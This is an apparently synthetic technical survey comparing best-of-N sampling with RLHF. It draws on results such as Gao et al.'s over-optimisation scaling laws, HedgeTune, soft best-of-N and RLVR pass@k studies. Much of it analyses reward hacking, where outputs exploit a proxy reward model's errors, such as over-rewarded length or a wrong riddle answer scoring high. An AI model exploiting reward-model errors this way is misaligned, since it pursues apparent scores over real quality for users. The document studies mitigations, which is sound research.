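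Developers could also use a χ² penalty in training. Huang and colleagues credit *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) with χPO, which does this with a fixed dataset. They say that χPO achieves the best possible dependence on coverage and squared error, whereas a KL penalty can fail to do so for every β. The error inequality explains this result because it holds for every policy, whether the developer trains it or samples from it. As in the inference-time version, the penalty also discourages rare responses that really are better.

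### Choosing how far to trust the scores

The table applies several methods to the opening example, with a temperature λ of 1 for soft best-of-N (own calculations).

| Method | Bad response scores 5 above the rest | 10 above the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| Exponential tilt, β = 1 | 13% | 96% |
| Soft best-of-1,000 | 12% | 61% |
| χ² penalty, β = 1 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
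| Random choice from the top 10% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

A developer with some access to the true reward can keep a simple method and tune its strength. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to quantiles, and finds the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-N, this means solving

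∫ r_true(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u from 0 to 1

The bracket is positive for quantiles above exp(−1/N), which is 0.94 at N = 16. A slight increase in N makes responses above this quantile more likely and those below it less likely. At the solution, the gains and losses cancel.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose proxy quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.9999, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-N is then 0.40 at N = 1, 0.60 at N = 3, 0.01 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 10,000, so it has two turning points. The average has at most one turning point if the true reward rises up to some proxy quantile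 and falls after it (own derivation). That pattern is plausible for a reward model that fails only at the top of its range, but a developer should check for it.

The calibration sample also has to include the reward model's errors. If one response in 1,000 is badly overscored, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including none of them (own calculation), and HedgeTune would then set N too high.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates that many responses plus one, and returns the highest-scoring response. With uniformly distributed rewards, its density ratio at quantile u is (μu + 1) · exp[μ(u − 1)]. This is close to the exponential form of the optimal policy, and its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal policy with the same average reward. For ordinary best-of-N, the gap is also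 small, at most 0.023 nats, reached at N = 3 (own calculation). In practice, the developer can adjust μ more finely than N because μ can take any positive value. Best-of-Poisson does not itself protect against a wrong reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the highest-scoring ones. When the reversal affected the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some runs with 25% of the labels flipped. Where over-optimisation occurred, tuning any of the three methods found the setting with the highest true reward. Where the proxy and true rewards conflicted throughout, the best setting reproduced the reference policy. These comparisons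 are stronger evidence for tuning with true scores than for any particular sampler.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study how soft best-of-N behaves without such tuning. The temperature lowers the largest possible density ratio from N to

N/[1 + (N−1) · exp(−R_max/λ)]

The logarithm of this expression bounds the KL divergence. With N = 1,000 and R_max/λ = 5, the expression gives a cap of 129, which explains why soft best-of-1,000 returns the bad response only 12% of the time in the left-hand column (own calculation).

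Their regret bound compares soft best-of-N with the policy that always returns a truly best response. Write p for the reference probability of the responses with the top proxy score, and p* for that of the truly best responses. Then

regret ≤ δ_λ · (1/√p + 1/√p*) + 2R_max · √[½ · log(1 + (1/p − 1)/N)] + λ · log(1/p*)

Here δ_λ measures the reward model's error. It approaches the root mean square error at high temperatures and the largest error at low ones. The bound for ordinary best-of-N omits the final term but depends on the largest error. If the largest error is far above the average, soft best-of-N can have a smaller bound than ordinary best-of-N at some temperature.

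A smaller upper bound on regret does not guarantee smaller regret, though, and these bounds can be very loose. In the opening example, the error term for ordinary best-of-N is about 33 times the error on the bad response, but the actual loss cannot exceed the error on that response (own calculation). Aminian and colleagues also report a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using a language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and a suitable temperature reduced the fall.

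With a single temperature, selection may be too weak on some prompts and rely too heavily on the reward model on others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the strength of selection separately for each prompt, using the distribution of that prompt's scores. It uses the Tsallis divergence, a family of penalties with KL at one end and χ² at the other. For a response that scores 10 units above the rest, with λ = 1, the weight before normalising is about 22,000 at the KL end, 36 halfway and 11 at the χ² end (own calculations).

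Best-of-Tails uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, not that a few have enormous scores. It scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and models the gap from the maximum with a parameter κ, which makes the average score κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 9, the average is 0.9, so selection can raise the proxy score by at most 0.1, and avoiding errors matters more. With κ = 1/9, the average is 0.1, so selection can raise it by up to 0.9, which justifies more risk (own calculations). Best-of-Tails estimates κ with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails, and moves towards χ² as κ grows.

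Hsu and colleagues report improvements over fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks, across several combinations of language and reward models. But the estimate uses only proxy scores, so it would be the same whether the top response in 1,000 was excellent or had been scored too highly. The method therefore adapts to how much selection could gain without accounting for the reward model's errors.

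Developers can also penalise responses that seem unlike the reward model's training data. They estimate how uncertain each score is and subtract a corresponding penalty before choosing the best response. If the penalty on the bad response in the one-in-a-million example were more than 19, its score would fall below those of the good responses, and even the tilt could then safely use a small β (own calculation). The other remedies limit how far any high score can raise a response's probability, whereas this one tries to identify the unreliable scores. It works only if the reward model's errors occur on responses that look unusual. A reward model that consistently overrates a common style would give those responses high scores with low uncertainty. Sriraman and Block describe the existing versions as ad hoc and say that none has a theoretical guarantee much better than best-of-N's.

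## How much preference data does each method need?

When RLHF and best-of-N use the same reward model, the amount of preference data they need can differ only because they apply the model to different responses or because the developer collects new comparisons as the policy changes.

In a simple case, both methods need the same amount of preference data. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed, and that the reward model adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation s times as large. At a given KL divergence, the noise divides the gain in true reward by √(1 + s²) for both best-of-N and the exponential tilt. Either method loses 1.9% of its gain with s = 0.2 and 0.5% with s = 0.1 (own calculations), so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. A reward model's squared error typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, and in this case the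 loss does too.

### Why a KL penalty reduces the data needed

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a related result for RLHF without assuming normal rewards. They ask how many labels an algorithm needs to come within ε of the highest possible value of the penalised objective, average reward minus β · KL. Earlier analyses gave an answer of order 1/ε², the same as for maximising reward alone. Zhao and colleagues show that the order of 1/(βε) is enough when ε is small and the reference policy has good coverage. They also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least the order of

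min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}

These expressions omit a factor that grows with the variety of reward functions the model could represent. The first term is smaller than the second whenever ε is below β. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 1 million (own calculation).

The improvement comes from the curvature of the penalised objective around its maximum. Write δ(y) for the reward model's error on response y. Training on the learned reward aims for a slightly wrong tilt, and its shortfall on the objective is β times its KL divergence from the correct one. For small errors, that divergence is about Var(δ)/(2β²), so

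shortfall ≈ Var(δ)/(2β)

with the variance taken over the tilt's responses (own derivation). Zhao and colleagues prove a version for errors of any size. Since the squared error falls as 1/M with M comparisons, so does the shortfall. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always returns the top-scoring response. An error of size δ can then make it choose a response that is worse by about δ, so the loss is proportional to the error itself and falls only as 1/√M.

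In the next example, the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their true rewards differ by 1, and β is 1 (own calculations).

| Difference according to the reward model | Better response returned | Change in average true reward | Shortfall on the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69.0% | −0.041 | 0.0042 |
| 0.9 | 71.1% | −0.020 | 0.0010 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 75.0% | +0.019 | 0.0010 |
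| 1.2 | 76.9% | +0.037 | 0.0037 |

The third column shows why Zhao and colleagues don't measure the error by reward alone. Average reward changes in proportion to the error, so the faster rate would not hold for it. Average reward also rises when the reward model exaggerates the difference, because the policy then moves further from the reference than the developer intended. The faster rate does apply to average reward if the developer adjusts β so that the learned policy has the same KL divergence from the reference as the optimal one. The shortfall in average reward is then also β times the divergence between the two policies, which is proportional to the squared error (own derivation). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) similarly contrasts the rates for making good final choices and for recovering the whole tilted distribution.

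### Which responses the data must cover

The shortfall depends on errors on the tilted policy's responses, but the comparisons often come from the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues measure this mismatch with D², the largest squared difference between two candidate reward functions on any response, divided by their average squared difference over reference responses. If D² is 100, two functions that typically differ by 0.1 on reference responses could differ by as much as 1 on some other response.

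The algorithm collects data in two stages. It first labels about D²/β² responses from the reference policy, enough to estimate the reward of every response to within β. It then computes the tilt for this rough reward and labels about 1/(βε) responses from the resulting policy. No response is more than about 55 times as likely under the policies that affect the final error as under this intermediate policy, so the new labels are directly relevant to that error. With β = 0.1, D² = 10 and ε = 0.001, the stages take about 1,000 and 10,000 labels, ignoring constants (own calculation). Poor coverage increases only the number of labels needed in the first stage.

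For comparisons, both stages have an extra factor of exp(B), where rewards range from 0 to B. If two responses differ in reward by 5, labelers choose the better one 99.3% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, so a comparison gives little information about the exact size of the gap.

A developer with a fixed dataset can't run the second stage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that the 1/ε rate is still possible if the data cover the optimal policy, but that poor coverage then multiplies the amount of data needed. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, give almost exact rates for numerical ratings when every response to every prompt has its own unrelated reward. With S prompts, A responses to each and n ratings, the shortfall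 is of the order of

S · A · C/(βn) for large β, and √(S · A · C/n) for small β

where C is the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and the reference. A is astronomically large for a language model, so these formulas describe how the shortfall changes, not how many labels a developer should buy. A real reward model has to generalise from the responses it has seen.

The algorithm behind these rates lowers the estimated reward of responses with few ratings. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the 1/ε rate is possible without this precaution, because a KL penalty limits how much the optimal policy can raise the probability of any response. But Ji and colleagues point out that its guarantee has a factor of exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 (own calculation).

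These theorems don't apply to best-of-N. However, its density ratio relative to the reference model never exceeds N, so a dataset of reference responses covers best-of-64 to within a factor of 64, whatever the rewards are.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

The results so far concern a fixed β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much further a policy should move as the data grow. Their answer is that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

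√min(log M, K)

for M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Gao and colleagues' earlier scaling laws gave no clean formula for the effect of data.

In Aouad and colleagues' model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of all responses admissible, and the developer chooses which pairs to compare before seeing any rewards. They prove that every policy satisfies

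gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K part is the upper bound that Mroueh proved. The data part follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. A response that appears in no comparison has an average expected reward, so choosing it gains nothing. A policy can therefore do no better than return the best response in the data, and the highest of k independent normal rewards is on average at most σ · √(2 log k) above the mean.

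A policy can come close to this ceiling if labelers compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of about exp(K) admissible responses from them and returns the best one. For large budgets, this achieves nearly σ · √(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The square root around 2M halves the logarithm, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2. The growth rate is the same if labelers make errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

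The table sets the law's constants aside (own calculations).

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget, log M (nats) | N with that KL divergence | Gain relative to 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2,700 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 27,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 270,000 | 1.12 |
| 100 million | 18.4 | 270 million | 1.41 |

Squaring the number of comparisons doubles the useful KL budget but raises the gain by only 41%. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons adds 0.69 nats to the budget and raises the gain by less than 4%.

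A developer cannot choose N from this table because the answer depends too much on the constants. With M = 10,000 and p = 1, the lower bound stops growing at about 5 nats (N of about 380) and the upper bound at about 10 nats (N of about 54,000). Taken literally, the law also implies that best-of-64 could use its full 3.17 nats after only 24 comparisons, which is far too few to train a reward model (own calculations).

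The law suggests that RLHF is more likely than best-of-N to run short of data, because it can move much further from the starting model. In one PPO run by Bai and colleagues, the KL divergence exceeded 25 nats. For log M to reach 25, M would have to be about 72 billion comparisons (own calculation). The run may have needed less data than that, since some of the divergence could have come from changes that have little to do with reward.

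This law's slow growth is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' fast rate. They hold the target policy fixed and let the reward model generalise, so more comparisons quickly remove the remaining error. Aouad and colleagues let the target policy move further as the data grow, and in their model a comparison gives information only about the responses being compared. Both results imply that, at a fixed KL budget, extra data eventually help little.

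### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using scores from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the true rewards. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used the reward model to label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they measured the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with each proxy at any N up to 8,192.

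For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak (R² = 0.992), compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. For the exponential tilt, approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, the same √log M fit had an R² of 0.991. Across all three proxy sizes, R² was between 0.970 and 0.992, and it never differed by more than 0.002 between the two methods. Best-of-N and the ideal RLHF policy therefore respond to extra data in much the same way, but the test did not include a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

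When simulated labeling errors changed about a third of the labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. With these errors, a line in log M fitted slightly better than one in √log M for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. The two are hard to tell apart over this range, because curves through the same endpoints differ by at most about 4% of the total rise (own calculation). But for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, statistical tests favoured √log M.

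The fit is better evidence for very slow growth than for the argument behind the formula. Each line had a free slope and intercept, so the experiment did not test the constants. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, and they evaluated on new prompts. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside them. If that were true, none of the proxies would have helped on the new prompts, so the gains must have come from generalisation, which the theory represents only through p.

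### One fixed dataset or repeated collection

Developers can also split a labeling budget across several rounds, each time comparing responses from the latest policy. Meta had about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets when it trained Llama 2, and collected about 1.4 million more during training. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on a 3-billion-parameter model with a fixed total of 77,000 comparisons. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward.

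| Method | New comparisons during training | True reward | True reward on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | none | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | none | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| DPO with repeated collection | 52,000 over three rounds | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Repeated collection did best. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers from repeated collection 42 times and those from ordinary DPO 13 times, with 45 ties. Zhao and colleagues also found a large benefit in a small synthetic test, where they took half of the labels from an intermediate policy.

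However, multi-step RSO achieved 85% of that improvement over DPO without any new comparisons (own calculation). RSO trains a reward model on the fixed dataset, generates new responses and uses the reward model to label them for DPO. The multi-step version approaches the tilt gradually, using a series of larger values of β. Much of the benefit of repeated collection may therefore come from training on new responses, even if a reward model labels them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained directly on comparisons, because rewards are simpler to learn. Best-of-N with a learned reward model has the same advantage.

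Best-of-N can also help RLHF collect data. In a larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues generated comparisons using both the current policy and best-of-8 applied to it. The best-of-8 responses are better on average, and their distribution has a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats from the current policy. Including them therefore trains the reward model on responses similar to those the policy is likely to produce next.

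Repeated collection can also help best-of-N if the developer labels the responses it selects and retrains the reward model. Suppose the first dataset contains 20,000 comparisons between reference responses, or 40,000 responses. Only about 625 of them are in the top 1/64 by proxy reward, where best-of-64 finds 63% of its answers. If the 20,000 comparisons were instead between best-of-64 winners, about 25,400 of the responses would be in this group (own calculations). The developer would then find overscored responses much sooner. They should also keep the original comparisons, so that the new reward model still gives ordinary bad answers low scores.

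Aouad and colleagues leave repeated collection to future work, but their model can be used to roughly estimate its value. With error-free labels, 10,000 comparisons chosen in advance are enough to fully rank 141 responses, the best of which averages 2.6σ above the mean. A knockout tournament uses each round's results to choose the next pairs, so the same number of comparisons can find the best of 10,001 responses, which averages 3.9σ above the mean (own calculations).

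The benefit of more preference data should level off sooner for best-of-N than for RLHF. Best-of-N always draws its candidates from the reference policy, so new comparisons help only until the reward model ranks the best candidates correctly. In later rounds, an RLHF policy can produce responses that were too rare to appear in the first dataset. Each round of comparisons lets the developer check the reward model on those responses before training the policy further.

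## What do experiments with trained models show?

Comparisons of best-of-N with trained policies usually start from Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. The team instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better.

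In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao et al. (2022) trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 pairs of responses labelled by a separate "gold" reward model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold model's score as the policy moved away from the reference policy. They scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1 and set the reference policy's average to 0.

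### The rise and fall of the gold score

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

RL: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

In these formulas, α and β are fitted constants that differ between the methods, and β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. The α term describes the early gains, which grow in proportion to √KL, as they would with normally distributed rewards. The β term describes the growing damage from the proxy's errors.

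Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores for N up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. They chose the form of the RL curve after trying several others, and they doubt that it holds near the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. If best-of-N peaked at 4 nats, with N at about 150, its gold score would not fall back to the reference policy's until 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples (own calculations). A developer who overshoots the best N by a factor of two or three therefore loses little, if the curve fits their reward model.

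Larger proxies did better. In RL, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size and only β fell as size increased, so a larger proxy mainly weakened the later decline. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

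Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall, because it would only make the gains smaller.

Gao and colleagues used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as one of their prompts. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model also makes mistakes, so the experiment measures how far small reward models' scores differ from a large one's. Gao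 and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not cover the further gap between the labels and what people want.

### Is KL a fair scale for comparing the methods?

RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Without a KL penalty, the divergence of RL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas the divergence of best-of-N grows with log N.

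RL and best-of-N looked much more alike when the team plotted gold score against proxy score. RL at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. The experiment therefore favours best-of-N under a tight KL limit, and RL if the developer cares only about the gold score and can stop at the peak.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. Suppose the reference policy begins 1% of its answers with "Sure", and training makes the model begin every answer that way. This adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than the whole divergence of best-of-64 (own calculation), without making the answers better or worse. Best-of-N does not make such changes unless the reward model favours them, because a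 response's density ratio to the reference policy depends only on its reward.

The same is true of the tilt. Much of RL's extra divergence may therefore come from imperfect training rather than from the RLHF objective. The extra divergence still matters to a developer who wants to limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

Most of the RL runs had no explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, but its gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, which slows drift from the reference even without a penalty.

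Their RL curve suggests that retraining the reward model during the run would help more. Suppose a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Each stage contributes (d/k) · [α − β · log(d/k)], so the total is

d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

With k stages, the gain over a single stage is β · d · log k, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

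### Comparisons judged by people and by GPT-4

In *WebGPT*, human judges preferred best-of-64 answers to the baseline's 68% of the time, and RL answers 58% of the time. A perfect selector would reach about 68% by choosing between only two baseline answers (own calculation). Some of this shortfall arises because judges often disagree even when one answer is better.

Nakano and colleagues also applied best-of-N to the RL model, but this brought little improvement over best-of-N alone. One explanation they suggest is that both methods exploit the same reward model, so adding the second introduces errors as well as improving the answers. Another is that RL makes the model's answers more alike, which leaves best-of-N less variety to choose from.

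The strength of the baseline also affected the result. Nakano and colleagues tuned the baseline's training time and sampling temperature, which closed much of the gap they had first seen between the baseline and RL. Best-of-N needed no such tuning beyond the choice of N. The most efficient N for a given amount of computation rose with model size, from 4 for the 760-million-parameter model to 64 for the largest.

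Later work also suggests that the difference between the methods comes more from the training than from the objective. Best-of-N outperformed every training method in Amini and colleagues' movie-review experiment, but in Aouad and colleagues' test, the ideal tilt responded to extra data almost exactly as best-of-N did.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions, to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven KL weights for each combination of method and model size, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

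Win rates generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak KL penalties did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference, and its win rate started to fall almost immediately. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation.

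Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the form of their best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the RL curve. Rafailov and colleagues' results therefore confirm the rise and fall but do not show that trained policies need a different formula from best-of-N.

These methods have no proxy reward to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. DPO's loss depends only on the log density ratios of the responses that appear in comparisons. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the dataset contains one comparison won by each of them. The loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives those two equal probability. A policy that gives them 1% each and the third response 98% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 49% each, although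 nobody has judged the third response.

Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a small artificial problem with one comparison, where all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. After accounting for model size, they also found that the accuracy of the rewards implied by their language models did not predict how well those models wrote.

### Why a training run misses the tilt

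With pass/fail rewards, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every prompt. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and β is 0.145, the factor is about 1,000 and the tilt solves the problem about half the time. But training can reinforce a correct answer only after one has been sampled. A run that draws 8 responses per prompt in each of 20 passes through the data has an 85% chance of never drawing a correct answer to this problem, assuming the success rate stays the same (own calculations).

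Some algorithms learn nothing from a prompt when every sampled response fails. GRPO, which is widely used for reasoning models, draws a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response fails, all the scores equal the average, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the prompt then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 responses has only a 7.7% chance of including at least one success (own calculation).

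Training can also make a rare correct approach even less likely to be sampled. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes an idealised model with two approaches to a problem, in which training settles on the wrong one before it has sampled the correct one.

Another difficulty is that the tilt gives each prompt its own ideal distribution, while a trained model uses one network for all prompts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) represents this as a choice among solution strategies that the prompts share. Suppose 80% of problems can be solved only with strategy A and 20% only with strategy B, and each strategy always succeeds on its own problems. The base model picks each strategy half the time, regardless of the problem. Training rewards A more often, so the model might end up using A 99% of the time.

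| | Correct on the first attempt | At least one correct in 16 attempts | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | over 99.9% | 0 |
| Trained model, same mix for every problem | 79.4% | 83.0% | 0.64 |
| Tilt for each problem | 99% | 100% | 0.64 |

The last row shows what is achievable at the same divergence if the network can tell the two types of problem apart (own calculations). Real networks can partly do this, so the second row overstates their limitations. Liu proves that no prompt's success rate would ever fall if every prompt had its own independent policy and training followed the exact gradient.

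Researchers also have to estimate a run's KL divergence from samples, and the estimates are noisy. For normally distributed rewards at a divergence of 2 nats, an average over 64 responses has a standard error of 0.25 nats. Rare changes are easy to miss, because if training raises the probability of a strange kind of response from almost zero to 1%, a batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no such response (own calculations).

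An estimate can even be right on average and still steer training to the wrong policy. Write ρ for π₀(y)/π(y), the reference probability of a sampled response divided by its current one. The average of

ρ − 1 − log ρ

over the policy's responses is exactly KL(π ‖ π₀). It is tempting to use this expression because it is never negative. But if the training code differentiates it separately for each sampled response, the average gradient is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The optimum is then proportional to π₀(y)/(λ − r(y)) for some constant λ, which is not the tilt. With two equally likely responses whose rewards are 0 and 1, and β at 0.1, the tilt returns the better one 99.995% of the time, while this policy does so 95.2% of the time (own derivation).

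### Reasoning models and checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this check instead of a learned reward model. Over-optimisation is then less of a concern, although a model can still be rewarded for a lucky guess. Some recipes therefore drop the KL penalty. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed the DAPO and Oat-Zero recipes and trained without the penalty to avoid restricting what the model could learn.

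Without a penalty, the objective rewards only correctness, so a policy that produces many correct solutions to a problem scores the same as one that always repeats a single correct solution. As β approaches zero, the tilt keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as in the reference policy, so even a tiny penalty would in theory preserve variety (own derivation). Yue and colleagues found that a model trained with a penalty weight of 0.001 was about as accurate on its first attempt as one trained without the penalty, but far less likely to solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts. This is the opposite of the effect expected in theory, though the result comes from only one setting on one set-up.

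Experiments of this kind mostly report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct, whereas best-of-N also has to select a correct sample. The two success rates are equal if the developer can run the checker when the model is in use, as with a program that comes with a full set of tests, but otherwise they can differ widely. In Chow and colleagues' tests on MATH, selecting answers with a learned reward model gave a success rate less than half of pass@32. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k because they wanted to know which problems a model can solve at all, and a poor selector would have missed some of them.

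The comparison covered Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and also included programming and image-based problems. The RL-trained models led when k, the number of samples per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

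The base models do not seem to have succeeded through lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve. The base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model did so for 23.

Another experiment compared the trained model's accuracy on one attempt with the base model's pass@256, which is its accuracy with 256 samples and a perfect selector. The researchers treat this as the most that RL could achieve. All six RL algorithms fell short of it by between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points, so the choice of algorithm made little difference.

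Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes existing solutions more likely without creating new ones. The evidence that it makes existing solutions more likely is stronger than the evidence that it creates no new ones. They found that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's responses, but this analysis used only two competition problems. The trained model's loss of variety did not fully explain why it fell behind the base model when each was given many attempts per problem (large k). Raising its temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped only slightly, and it still fell behind.

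### How much is the training worth in samples?

The results in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) allow a more direct comparison. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set with 8 responses per problem and no KL penalty. For the trained model in the table, they used W-RF, an algorithm that gives correct answers less weight than incorrect ones, for 20 passes through the data.

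| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@2 | Trained, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | Trained, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 76.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 34.8% | 38.9% | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

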